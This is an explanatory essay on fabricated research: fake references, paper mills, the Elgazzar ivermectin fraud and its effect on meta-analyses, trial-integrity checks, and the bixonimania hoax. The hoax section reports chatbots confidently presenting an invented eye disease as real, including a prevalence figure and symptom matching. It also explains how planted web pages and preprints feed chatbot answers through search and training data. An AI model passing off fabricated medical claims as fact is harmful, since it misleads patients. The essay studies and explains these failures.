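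Press accounts mix two measures, the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference and the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. A paper with five fabricated references counts five times in the second measure.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | 4 |
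| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (end of year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The "12-fold" increase in the headlines is the rise in the last column from 4 to 51.3. The share of affected papers rose about sixfold between 2023 and 2025 and tenfold by early 2026. CIDRAP calls the last column only a "fabrication rate", but it must count references, because 56.9 papers in 10,000 would be 1 in 176, not 1 in 277. The same article gives rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. These are probably rates of affected papers, since the whole audit averages about 11 affected papers per 10,000.

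The Lancet audit's rate works out at about one fake in 7,600 references at the end of 2025, far below the one in 370 that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central that August. The most likely reason is that Topaz's team, which did the Lancet audit, could check only references with an identifier and left out more than 28 million others. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many of the fakes are presumably among those left out. The team's figure is therefore best read as a minimum, though a slightly uncertain one, because about one in eleven of its system's detections was wrong. Zhao and colleagues also think their own estimate is low, since they counted only references with non-existent titles. Neither audit looked for real papers cited in support of claims they don't make, which Zhao and colleagues believe is the more common problem.

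Both audits may already be out of date. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 test in which 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake, and found that recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Papers take months to appear, so the improvement may not have reached journals by February 2026, when the Lancet audit ended. Authors may also keep using older or cheaper models.

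Neither audit measures fabricated research. A hallucinated reference shows that the authors did not check their citations, but their experiments may be genuine. An invented trial can also have accurate references, especially if its author used a recent model.

### Do the fakes reach disputed subjects?

A paper mill's customers want a paper that nobody examines closely, so mills have good reason to avoid subjects where rivals check every figure. Richardson and colleagues found some evidence for this by comparing neighbouring fields of RNA biology. Journals had retracted only about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. The yearly retraction rate peaked at about 2.5% for circular RNAs, and at about 4% for microRNAs in cancer and for long non-coding RNAs. Scrutiny doesn't seem to explain these differences, because journals corrected between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers in every field.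 Richardson suspects in the blog post that mills prefer fields where they can quickly combine new elements in an old template.

MicroRNAs in cancer, for example, were a fashionable subject, and thousands of researchers were publishing similar small studies of them. Paper mills seem to choose crowded subjects where one more result surprises nobody. Retraction rates also depend on where investigators have learned to look, and corrections of honest errors are only an imperfect guide to that.

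The cancer screen by Scancar and colleagues similarly flagged more than 10% of papers in basic cancer biology but under 2% in epidemiology and health policy, the areas more likely to cause public arguments. But the retracted papers used to train the model came mostly from laboratory subjects, so it may be worse at recognising fakes in other fields. The NHANES papers, which are epidemiology, are as formulaic as any in cancer biology.

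A 2024 study of Google Scholar found the opposite pattern, with AI-generated papers clustering on contested subjects. Both findings can be true, because Google Scholar also lists student work and other documents that no journal has reviewed, and many of their authors have no connection to paper mills. Someone who wants to influence an argument has no reason to buy authorship of a microRNA paper. The clustering is also hard to interpret without knowing how much ordinary research the same subjects attract.

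The evidence that mills prefer quiet, crowded fields seems stronger so far, because it rests on much larger samples and on comparisons between similar fields. But formulaic papers can enter a dispute without anyone aiming them at it. One careful analysis of NHANES found that the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared once it accounted for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues found three simpler papers that reported the link. Together these had 30 citations, while the careful analysis had two. A reader who counts papers or citations would get the wrong impression.

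Mill papers can reach decision-makers in the same way. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited them. A citation in a guideline or policy document means its writers treated the paper as evidence, though the paper may not have changed their advice.

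How long a dispute lasts probably matters more than its subject. A paper mill needs a template and usually takes months to get a paper into a journal, so it could hardly have affected the few weeks in which laboratories tested LK-99. Mills have much more opportunity in slow disputes, such as whether a supplement prevents a disease or a molecule predicts survival, where small, similar studies accumulate for years. Generative AI could shorten the delay by producing new templates as soon as a subject becomes popular, and posting to a preprint server would avoid the wait for a journal.

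## How far can fake studies move a scientific conclusion?

One fake study can greatly change a conclusion when researchers pool it with a few genuine ones. This happened with ivermectin, a cheap antiparasitic drug that many people hoped would treat COVID-19.

### Ivermectin, 2020 to 2022

In November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt posted a preprint about 400 COVID-19 patients in four groups of 100. Two groups, one with mild or moderate illness and one with severe illness, had supposedly received ivermectin, and the other two standard care. The team reported far fewer deaths with the drug. By July 2021 the preprint had about 30 citations, and several meta-analyses included it.

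Jack Lawrence, a medical student, had found plagiarised passages in the preprint and wanted to see the patient records. Its authors had put them on a paid file-sharing site behind a password, 1234, which Lawrence guessed. He then asked for help from Nick Brown, co-inventor of the GRIM test, which detects impossible averages.

In *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin* (steamtraen blog, 2021), Brown showed that the records of about 79 of the 200 patients in the standard-care groups were near-copies of other patients' records. The copied rows had the same symptoms, measurements, dates and even misspelling, "coguh". A few initials and values differed, so Brown ruled out accidental copying and thought that someone had altered the copies by hand. Random allocation also seemed to have failed, since 14 of the severe cases on ivermectin had asthma and none of those on standard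 care did.

The death counts did not match either. Lawrence told reporters that Elgazzar's team had claimed four deaths among the milder patients on standard care, while the file contained none (MalaysiaNow, 2021). For severe patients on ivermectin, the team had claimed two deaths, while the file contained four. Both of the team's figures made the drug look better than the file did. Elgazzar did not reply to questions about the data.

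By then the trial had influenced a prominent meta-analysis. Early in 2021 Andrew Hill, a clinical researcher known for his work on HIV, had presented pooled results with a risk ratio for death of 0.17, meaning the risk was 83% lower with the drug. Paul Sax, editor of *Open Forum Infectious Diseases*, recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that he invited Hill to submit the work. Hill had checked with the team behind the largest trial, presumably Elgazzar's, and the team repeatedly assured him that its data were sound. Further studies reduced the estimated benefit to 56%, and the journal published the meta-analysis on 6 July 2021.

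Research Square, the preprint server, withdrew the Elgazzar preprint eight days later. On 9 August the journal published an expression of concern about the meta-analysis by Hill's team, which agreed to retract and revise it, according to Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta analysis to be retracted revised say authors* (2021). The revised version, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), separated the trials by quality. The risk ratio was 0.08 in the "potentially fraudulent" trial and 0.96, or almost no effect, in the trials at low risk of bias.

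Later reviews also found no clear benefit from ivermectin. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, dropped seven of the 14 trials in its earlier review and added four new ones for its 2022 review, *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) pooled 40 trials with 23,243 participants.

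| Analysis | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hill's first presentation, early 2021 | 0.17 | 0.08–0.35 |
| Hill's published version, July 2021 | 0.44 | significant |
| Hill's revision, low-risk trials only, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.56–1.66 |
| Cochrane, outpatients, 2022 | 0.77 | 0.47–1.25 |
| Cochrane, hospital patients, 2022 | 0.60 | 0.14–2.51 |
| Wang and colleagues, outpatients, 2026 | 0.88 | 0.55–1.42 |
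| Wang and colleagues, hospital patients, 2026 | 0.94 | 0.74–1.20 |

The fraudulent study was only partly responsible for ivermectin's apparent benefit. Sax writes that the effect disappeared once Hill's team excluded the flawed studies as well as the fraudulent one. Some of the benefit may also have come from treating a different infection. Ivermectin kills the worm that causes strongyloidiasis, and steroids, a standard treatment for severe COVID-19, can make that infection deadly. In *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19*, a pooled analysis of 12 trials, the risk ratio was 0.25 where the worm is common and 0.84, not significantly different from no effect, where it is rare. The comparison is fragile because only four trials came from places where the worm is common. If it's right, some honest trials did find a benefit, but it came from killing the worm and not from acting against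 the virus.

The preprint's effect on doctors' prescribing is also hard to judge. American pharmacies dispensed about 3,600 ivermectin prescriptions a week before the pandemic and about 39,000 in the first week of January 2021, according to Mac Sweeney's *The Last Drop*. The preprint was then less than two months old, and advocacy groups and politicians were already promoting the drug. Still, false hope led so many patients to take ivermectin that researchers had to run large trials of it despite its weak rationale. One hospital trial, which recruited mostly in Pakistan, ran until September 2022 and found no persuasive sign of benefit in 150 patients.

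### How often do retracted trials change a pooled result?

Ivermectin could be an extreme case. To find out how often bad trials matter, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials. They found that 312 of these trials had been included in a total of 4,095 meta-analyses, across 847 systematic reviews. They reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses exactly, then removed the retracted trials and recalculated each result.

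| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Nearly four in five results kept their direction and significance. The typical meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, which made up about a sixth of its studies. Results about side effects reversed more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), probably because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

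These figures partly measure how fragile small meta-analyses are. Removing any trial, even a sound one, leaves less data and can make a result lose statistical significance, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. About 71% of the retractions involved problems with the data. Removing those trials reversed the direction of the result in 8.5% of cases, compared with 8.0% for trials retracted for other reasons. If false data were the main cause of the changes, we would expect a larger gap.

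In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial. The team counted the loss of all evidence as a change in both direction and significance, so these cases may account for many of the 218 meta-analyses they describe as substantially affected.

However, the study covers only trials that journals have retracted, so undetected fakes remain in the pool both before and after the recalculation. Smaller studies have produced conflicting results on the effect of removing retracted papers. According to *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications*, one team found no significant change when it removed them from a sample of 229 meta-analyses, while another found that results changed in more than half of the 22 it examined.

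The 218 affected meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, and Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on those reviews. The guidelines did not always use the affected result. For example, one review compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. Across all 19 trials, patients on one drug had a 36% higher risk of nausea than patients on the other. Only three trials remained after the retracted ones were removed, and they showed no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited that review but did not use the comparison.

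Retraction also comes too late to protect most reviews. Journals took a median of 21 months to retract the trials. But 324 of the 847 reviews (38%) were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Only about 5% of reviews were later corrected, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

### One fake among four honest trials

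A small example shows why one fake study can have so much influence. Suppose five trials test whether a drug prevents deaths. Researchers usually pool the logarithm of the risk ratio, which is 0 if the drug does nothing and negative if it saves lives. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error.

Four honest trials each find exactly 0 and have a weight of 25. The fifth is a fake with a value of −0.9, equivalent to 59% fewer deaths. It claims enough patients to have a weight of 50. The pooled value is

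(4 × 25 × 0 + 50 × (−0.9)) ÷ (4 × 25 + 50) = −45 ÷ 150 = −0.30.

This corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.74, or 26% fewer deaths. The standard error is 1 ÷ √150, or about 0.08, so the log risk ratio is about 3.7 standard errors from zero (z = 3.7). Researchers normally call a result significant if z is above 1.96, so this one looks very convincing, though no real patient benefited.

Adding genuine trials dilutes the effect of a fake one slowly. With ten genuine trials, the apparent reduction in deaths is 14% and still significant. It takes 20 to make the result non-significant (z below 1.96), and the pooled estimate is still an 8% reduction. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that the odds of a reversed direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of ten studies as for those of 20 or more.

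The example uses a fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the trials measure the same underlying effect. Many reviewers use a random-effects model, which lets the true effect vary between trials and so weights them more equally. A standard version of that model gives a pooled effect of −0.19 for the five trials, which is not significant (z = 0.9). Reviewers could also see that the fake disagrees with the other four trials, since chance explains only about 15% of the variation between the five results, but this wouldn't show them which trial is wrong. These safeguards also weaken if several fakes report similar benefits, as papers built from a paper mill's template might.

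### What a careful reader should believe

Fakes also weaken genuine evidence, even for readers who know about them. Suppose a well-designed study has an 80% chance of a positive result if a claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true (0.8 ÷ 0.05), so a reader who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should now be 94% confident in it.

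Now suppose half of all reports are fake, the fakes are always positive, and the reader can't tell which reports are fake. If the claim is true, the chance of a positive report is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. If it is false, the chance is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525. The ratio of these chances is about 1.7, so the same reader should be only 63% confident in the claim.

| Share of reports that are fake | How many times likelier a positive report is if the claim is true | Confidence after one positive report, starting from 50% |
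|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 94% |
| 1% | 13.5 | 93% |
| 5% | 8.3 | 89% |
| 10% | 5.7 | 85% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 63% |

Even if only 5% of reports are fake, a positive report carries roughly half as much weight, because fakes are then about as common as the false positives that honest research produces. A screen of cancer papers by Scancar and colleagues suggested that 7% to 10% came from paper mills, after correcting for the screening model's errors. Half would be a very high share for a whole field, but in a heated dispute with only a few reports, a reader might reasonably suspect half of them.

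An honest laboratory's positive report gets the same discount as any other. At a 50% share of fakes, five independent positive reports together carry slightly less weight than one did without fakes. Negative reports keep their full weight, because no fake in this example is negative. Readers should therefore give a failed replication more weight than a successful one. If people also faked failures, as a competitor might, negative reports would lose weight too.

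The loss occurs because readers can't tell fake reports from genuine ones. Removing nine in ten of the fakes without removing any genuine reports would raise the ratio from 1.7 to 6, still well short of the 16 it would be with no fakes.

### Misleading people with genuine results

It's possible to mislead people without fabricating anything. In the 1950s American tobacco companies responded to evidence that smoking causes cancer by promoting real studies that seemed to favour them. In 1954 their research committee sent a pamphlet of such material to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) used computer simulations to test whether this strategy could mislead people who reason well.

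In their model, scientists choose between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether its rate is 55% or 45%. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it on a fixed number of patients, perhaps ten, and share the results with the colleagues they are linked to. Everyone then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

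Policymakers run no experiments. They start out doubtful about B and listen to some of the scientists. In selective sharing, a propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B worked less than half the time.

In a trial of ten patients, B will look worse than A about 26% of the time by chance, even though B is better. If 20 scientists each run such a trial, about five will get an unlucky result each round. When B works for four patients out of ten, an observer should multiply the odds that B is better by (0.45 ÷ 0.55)², or 0.67. An average honest result multiplies the odds by 1.22. Five results of four out of ten therefore cancel out ten average honest results, and some unlucky results are worse than four out of ten.

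Weatherall and colleagues ran each version of the model 1,000 times. In many versions, the scientists correctly agreed on B while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was better. The policymakers did better if they listened to more scientists or if B's advantage was larger. Bigger studies also helped because they rarely made B look worse by chance. With 1,000 patients in each experiment, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. Adding scientists could make the policymakers do worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists mainly gave the propagandist more results that favored A by chance.

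The propagandist can also run experiments and publish only the ones that favour A. Small studies suit this best. In 1,000 single-patient studies of B, B would fail in about 450, and these could be published as evidence against it, whereas one study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour B. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reported one result from each side slowed the policymakers' progress towards the truth, though they still moved towards it.

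These results depend on strong assumptions. The policymakers accept every result and never ask why the propagandist shares only results unfavourable to B. They can also count the same study twice, once from a scientist and once from the propagandist. When the team ruled out double counting, the propagandist's effect shrank but did not disappear. All the scientists in the model are honest and use the same methods. The reported averages leave out the runs in which the scientists failed to reach the right answer, at most 10% of the total. The team did not fit the model to data from any real dispute and concedes that modelling alone can't prove that the tobacco strategy worked.

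Weatherall and colleagues conclude that outright fraud is often unnecessary, as well as riskier and less effective than selective sharing. They did not simulate fraud, so their argument rests mostly on cost and risk. Generative AI has since made fabrication much cheaper, though a forger still risks exposure. The argument seems strongest where many small, noisy studies already exist, as with ivermectin, because even a useless drug will look good in some of them.

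### Checking trials before pooling them

Systematic reviewers counter selective sharing by collecting every trial that meets their criteria, whatever its result, but a fake trial can meet those criteria too. Reviewers normally assess each trial's risk of bias from flaws in its design or conduct, such as poor randomisation. These assessments assume that the trial happened as described, so reviewers need a separate check of whether it is believable.

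Wilkinson and colleagues developed the INSPECT-SR checklist for this purpose. They want two reviewers to apply it independently to every eligible trial before anyone extracts data. The reviewers rate each trial as raising no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns. They leave out the trials with serious concerns and calculate the result with and without those that raise some concerns. In the five-trial example, leaving out the fake would bring the pooled effect back to zero.

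Requiring trials to be registered in advance, one of the simplest checks, would probably have been enough in the case of ivermectin. Elgazzar and colleagues registered their trial only after posting their first results, according to Brown. For its 2022 update, Cochrane accepted only trials registered in advance. Of the seven trials it dropped, six failed that rule and the other was not randomised. Registration doesn't prove that a trial took place, but the rule is quick to apply and doesn't require reviewers to accuse anyone.

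More thorough checking is slow. Testers of INSPECT-SR typically needed 45 minutes per trial. At that rate, two reviewers would spend a combined 30 hours on a review of 20 trials, before settling any disagreements. Writing to authors takes longer still. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 study, applied a similar tool to reviews of COVID-19 treatments. The first assessment took between 21 and 27 minutes per trial. The reviewers then sent authors 165 queries and received 35 replies. The replies cleared 28 trials, so some of the doubts came from poor reporting, not bad data.

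Strict checks also remove a lot of evidence. In the COVID-19 study, the median number of trials per review fell from 11 to three when the team kept only those that raised no concern. Many of the excluded trials may have been honest but left questions unanswered. In *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a 2026 analysis of a fertility treatment, all 14 trials with a full published report but no patient-level records failed the checklist, mostly over registration, sample size or the main outcome. Seven of the eight trials that came with records passed, but they faced different checks, so the two pass rates aren't directly comparable.

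Losing honest trials makes an answer less precise. In the five-trial example, suppose reviewers removed the fake and, by mistake, two honest trials. The estimate would still show no effect on deaths, but its confidence interval would run from 24% fewer deaths to 32% more, compared with 18% fewer to 22% more with all four honest trials. This loss of precision is a much smaller error than a false 26% benefit. But when few patients remain, there may be no usable answer. Cochrane's 2022 update included five trials of ivermectin in hospital patients, but based its estimate for deaths on only three of them, with 230 participants. That estimate was compatible with anything from 86% fewer deaths to two and a half times as many.

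The checks also leave room for judgement. INSPECT-SR doesn't set a number of failed checks that makes a trial untrustworthy, so in a live dispute reviewers could be harsher on trials that contradict their own view. Wilkinson and colleagues reduce this risk by asking for two independent assessments and published reasons, and they advise including at least one reviewer who knows the subject. They also want funders to allow more time and money for the work.

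## What do chatbots and search engines do with fake papers?

Researchers who pool trials can check each one and leave out those they distrust. People who ask a chatbot about a disputed finding rarely do this, because the chatbot has already chosen the sources and gives a confidently worded answer. In 2024, a team in Sweden showed how easily a fake paper can get into such an answer.

### An eye condition that nobody has

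Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web becomes a chatbot's answer. She recalls in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that few of them knew where language models get their material. So her team invented bixonimania, a condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens.

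In March 2024 the team published the first of two posts on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints followed on Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 26 April, described software that could supposedly recognise the condition in photographs. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, reported a randomised trial of blue light.

The team filled both preprints with warnings. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, has a name that roughly translates as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The funders included the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". The first preprint thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and calls its accuracy an impressive feat because "this entire paper is made up". The second describes recruiting "fifty made-up individuals"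 and reports the strongest effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* quotes Osmanovic Thunström explaining that the condition's name was also a warning to doctors, because "mania" is a psychiatric term.

A reader who missed the jokes could have told from the numbers that the trial was fake. Participants rated the pinkness of their eyelids from 1 to 10. The blue-light group's average started at 7 and rose by 3, so all fifty people would have had to finish on exactly 10. The two groups, supposedly formed at random, started three points apart, and the preprint's table gives a probability below 0.1% that such a gap would arise by chance.

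The admissions appear in the results of the first preprint and the methods of the second, not at the start of the papers as NDTV reports. The first abstract contains no warning. The only hint in the second is the odd skin types, though its title mentions an "r-BS design". Anyone who read only the abstracts, as busy researchers often do, could easily have believed the condition was real.

Chatbots were soon presenting bixonimania as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it an intriguing and relatively rare condition, and on the same day Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light. Perplexity, a search engine that answers in sentences, said it affected one person in 90,000. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition.

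Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name and others from asking about discoloured eyelids. The second kind is more worrying, because those users had never heard of the condition until a chatbot mentioned it. But Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

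### Training data and live search

A fake paper's claims can end up in a chatbot's answers through the model's training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text, much of it from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has been copying web pages since 2007. They filter the text and train the model to predict it. Training usually happens months before the model's public release, and the trained model contains no list of where each claim came from.

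A fake paper can also get into a chatbot's answer through live search. The chatbot turns the user's question into a web search, adds text from some of the results to the question, and has the model write an answer based on both. A page can therefore influence an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it, without any change to the model. If the answer includes links, the user can at least look at the source.

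The dates suggest that the first answers about bixonimania came from live search. Copilot repeated the claim on 13 April 2024, according to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*. The team submitted the first preprint on 15 April, so Copilot must have drawn on the blog posts or something based on them. The posts were about four weeks old, probably too recent to be in any model's training data. This rests on one date from a trade blog, but Osmanovic Thunström also remembers that the chatbots picked up the blog posts immediately.

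The preprints may have contributed later. Perplexity's figure of one in 90,000 matches the first abstract, although the blog post about how many people had the condition may have given the same number. By 2026 the preprints had also been online long enough to enter the training data of newer models. Outsiders can't easily check whether they did, because developers seldom publish all their training data.

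### How a real paper came to cite it

In November 2024 the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The researchers, dermatologists at a medical college in Mullana, India, found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time at screens. In the discussion, they described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition linked to blue light and cited one of the fake papers, which seemed to explain their result.

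The authors almost certainly did not read the preprint closely. They may have relied on its abstract or accepted a reference that an AI tool suggested, but nobody has established which. The audits of hallucinated references would not have caught this reference, because the preprint existed and had a valid identifier.

Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots ranked the fake condition higher once a peer-reviewed article had mentioned it. This is her impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible because a system that preferred journal articles to preprints would now have found a journal article mentioning the condition.

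People can be poor judges of such material even when they know that someone is lying. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, a commentary by two Cambridge social scientists, describes an event at which four speakers presented research and the audience voted on who was deceiving them. The two honest speakers received the most votes. One had results that seemed too good to be true, and the other worked in galactic archaeology, which sounded like an invented field. The event was more a game than an experiment, because the organisers had deliberately made the talks outlandish.

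### After the report in Nature

The hoax became widely known in April 2026, when Nature published an article about it. The reporter had asked ChatGPT about bixonimania the month before. According to Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, ChatGPT first said it was probably a made-up or fringe label, but a few days later described it as real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. Google told Nature that Gemini's answers had come from an earlier model.

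NDTV reports that chatbots began to change their answers after Osmanovic Thunström wrote publicly about the experiment. This doesn't show that they had become better at recognising fake research, because a search for "bixonimania" now brings up a Wikipedia entry and news stories that call it a hoax. A system can give the right answer by repeating them, so the name is no longer much use as a test.

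Preprints.org withdrew the preprints. Its notice for the second, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), is dated 10 April 2026 and gives fabricated content as the reason. By then the server had hosted the text for 23 months. Five days later, the Preprints.org Editorial Office (2026) argued in *Preprints in the Age of AI* that AI systems appear to treat early research as if it had passed peer review, and that AI developers need to fix this. It added that since 2024 the server had introduced more detailed checks on authors and rules on disclosing AI use, and had given its advisory board a larger role.

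The statement is right that the "not peer-reviewed" label gets lost. But peer review at Cureus did not stop the claim, and the server's own screening had let through a paper that was described in its own text as made up.

### What one planted fake can show

Because the team had coined the word, any chatbot that used it must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the team's texts. An answer that repeats an ordinary false claim is much harder to trace.

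A single case can't show how often chatbots repeat fake research, or whether they would have repeated these claims without the preprints. Most of the answers also came from 2024 systems, which are far weaker than today's. The hoax was unusually easy to pull off because no genuine page mentioned bixonimania, so a search for the name could return only the hoaxers' material. In most scientific disputes, a search also finds critics and failed replications. The bixonimania case is more like the first days of a dispute over something newly named. When the LK-99 preprints appeared in July 2023, for example, there was hardly anything else to read about the compound.

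The ethical objection is that the team put false medical advice where patients could find it. The first preprint said that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Someone with an eye infection could have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor. The team knew by spring 2024 that chatbots were repeating the claim, yet the preprints stayed online for nearly two more years. The Preprints.org Editorial Office objects that fabricated submissions could undermine trust and strain servers unnecessarily.

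Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted doctors and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. An imaginary cause of pink eyelids is milder than an imaginary cancer drug, and no one has reported an injury. Still, the long exposure is hard to justify, since a few weeks would have been enough to make the point. Researchers could also ask chatbots about papers that journals have already retracted. This would add no new falsehoods to the web, but it would not let them follow a claim from its first appearance.

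### Fakes that nobody planted as a test

Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, contains AI-written papers that nobody meant as an experiment. Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched it for two stock phrases that ChatGPT used when explaining the limits of its knowledge. An author who leaves such a phrase in a paper has almost certainly pasted in a chatbot's reply. They found 227 papers. In 88 the use of AI was declared or legitimate, for example because the paper was about chatbots, and in the other 139 it appeared to be hidden.

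| Subject of the paper | In journals listed in major databases | In other journals | Student work | Working papers, mostly preprints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 5 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 32 |
| Environment | 3 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Health | 4 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Other | 7 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 60 |
| All | 19 | 89 | 19 | 12 | 139 |

Haider and colleagues say 57% of the papers concern policy-relevant subjects that are open to manipulation. That figure includes computing, the largest of the three subjects they name. Health and the environment together make up 34% of the papers.

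The researchers worry most about "evidence hacking", the coordinated and malicious manipulation of the evidence a society relies on. Climate-change deniers, for instance, already support their case with poor or fraudulent studies, and AI makes it easier to produce more. The danger is real, but these 139 papers are weak evidence that anyone is manipulating evidence this way. A careful manipulator would be unlikely to leave a chatbot's disclaimer in the text, and 19 of the papers were student work. The study also shows that authors hid their use of AI, but not that they invented data. However, the search could find only the most careless cases, so we can't infer much from it about how many careful ones exist.

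Google Scholar helps such papers pass as research. Its software adds documents based mainly on technical criteria, and individual authors can upload their own. Haider points out in the University of Borås' *AI-fabricated “junk science” floods Google Scholar* that the search engine is not an academic database and has no quality assurance. Users can't limit a search to peer-reviewed work. Haider and colleagues recommend adding such a filter. It would remove many of the papers in the table, but the Cureus article on dark circles and some of the papers in established journals would remain.

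### Why a correction may not reach the answer

Retracting a paper does not change a model already trained on it. Developers would have to retrain or adjust the model, or connect it to a search tool that finds the retraction notice.

Copies of fake papers cause trouble for live search because a journal can mark its own version as retracted but has no control over the others. Haider and colleagues searched for the health and environment papers by title and found the 20 health papers at 46 web addresses and the 27 environment papers at 56. Many copies were on ResearchGate, a social network for researchers, and a few were on X. The licence on the bixonimania preprints allows anyone to copy and republish them.

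Corrections written for the public can quickly change chatbots' answers. Full Fact tested chatbots on false news claims, including a fake picture of a Ryanair plane and a video with a misleading caption. All the chatbots that had got these two wrong gave correct answers after the charity published its fact checks. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT. News claims are also easier to correct than research, since few doubtful papers get their own fact check.

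Journals write retraction notices mainly for people who already know the paper. Cureus retracted the article on dark circles on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it, and only after Nature had contacted the journal, according to Tangermann. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), cites three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the decision. It doesn't mention bixonimania, so someone searching for that word could find the article and miss the notice.

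## Can provenance records show that evidence is genuine?

Provenance records attach information to a genuine file when a device creates it, so anyone who receives the file can check where it came from. This avoids a problem with retraction notices, which have to reach every copy of a bad paper after it has spread. The leading system is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

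### How a signed record works

When someone takes a photograph with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the camera's software records statements about the picture, such as the device, the time and any processing. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the image data. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different string. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, so two different files will practically never share one.

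A hash alone doesn't show who made it. Anyone can run the same public formula on a faked image, as Jones (2024) points out in *Feasibility of technical solutions for the detection of falsified images in research*, a report for the publishers' association STM. The camera therefore signs the statements and the hash with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Others can use the matching public key to check a signature but not to create one. The signed bundle, which C2PA calls a manifest, is usually stored in the image file.

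A program that reads Content Credentials recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one and uses the public key to check the signature. It also looks for the signer's certificate, a digital document that links the key to its owner, on a list of trusted certificates. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2025), describes a second list for services that supply trusted time stamps, which let a viewer confirm years later that the certificate was valid when it was used to sign.

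If every check succeeds, the viewer knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Whether the viewer should believe the statements in it still depends on how far they can trust the signer, as Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report.

### One microscope image, from instrument to published figure

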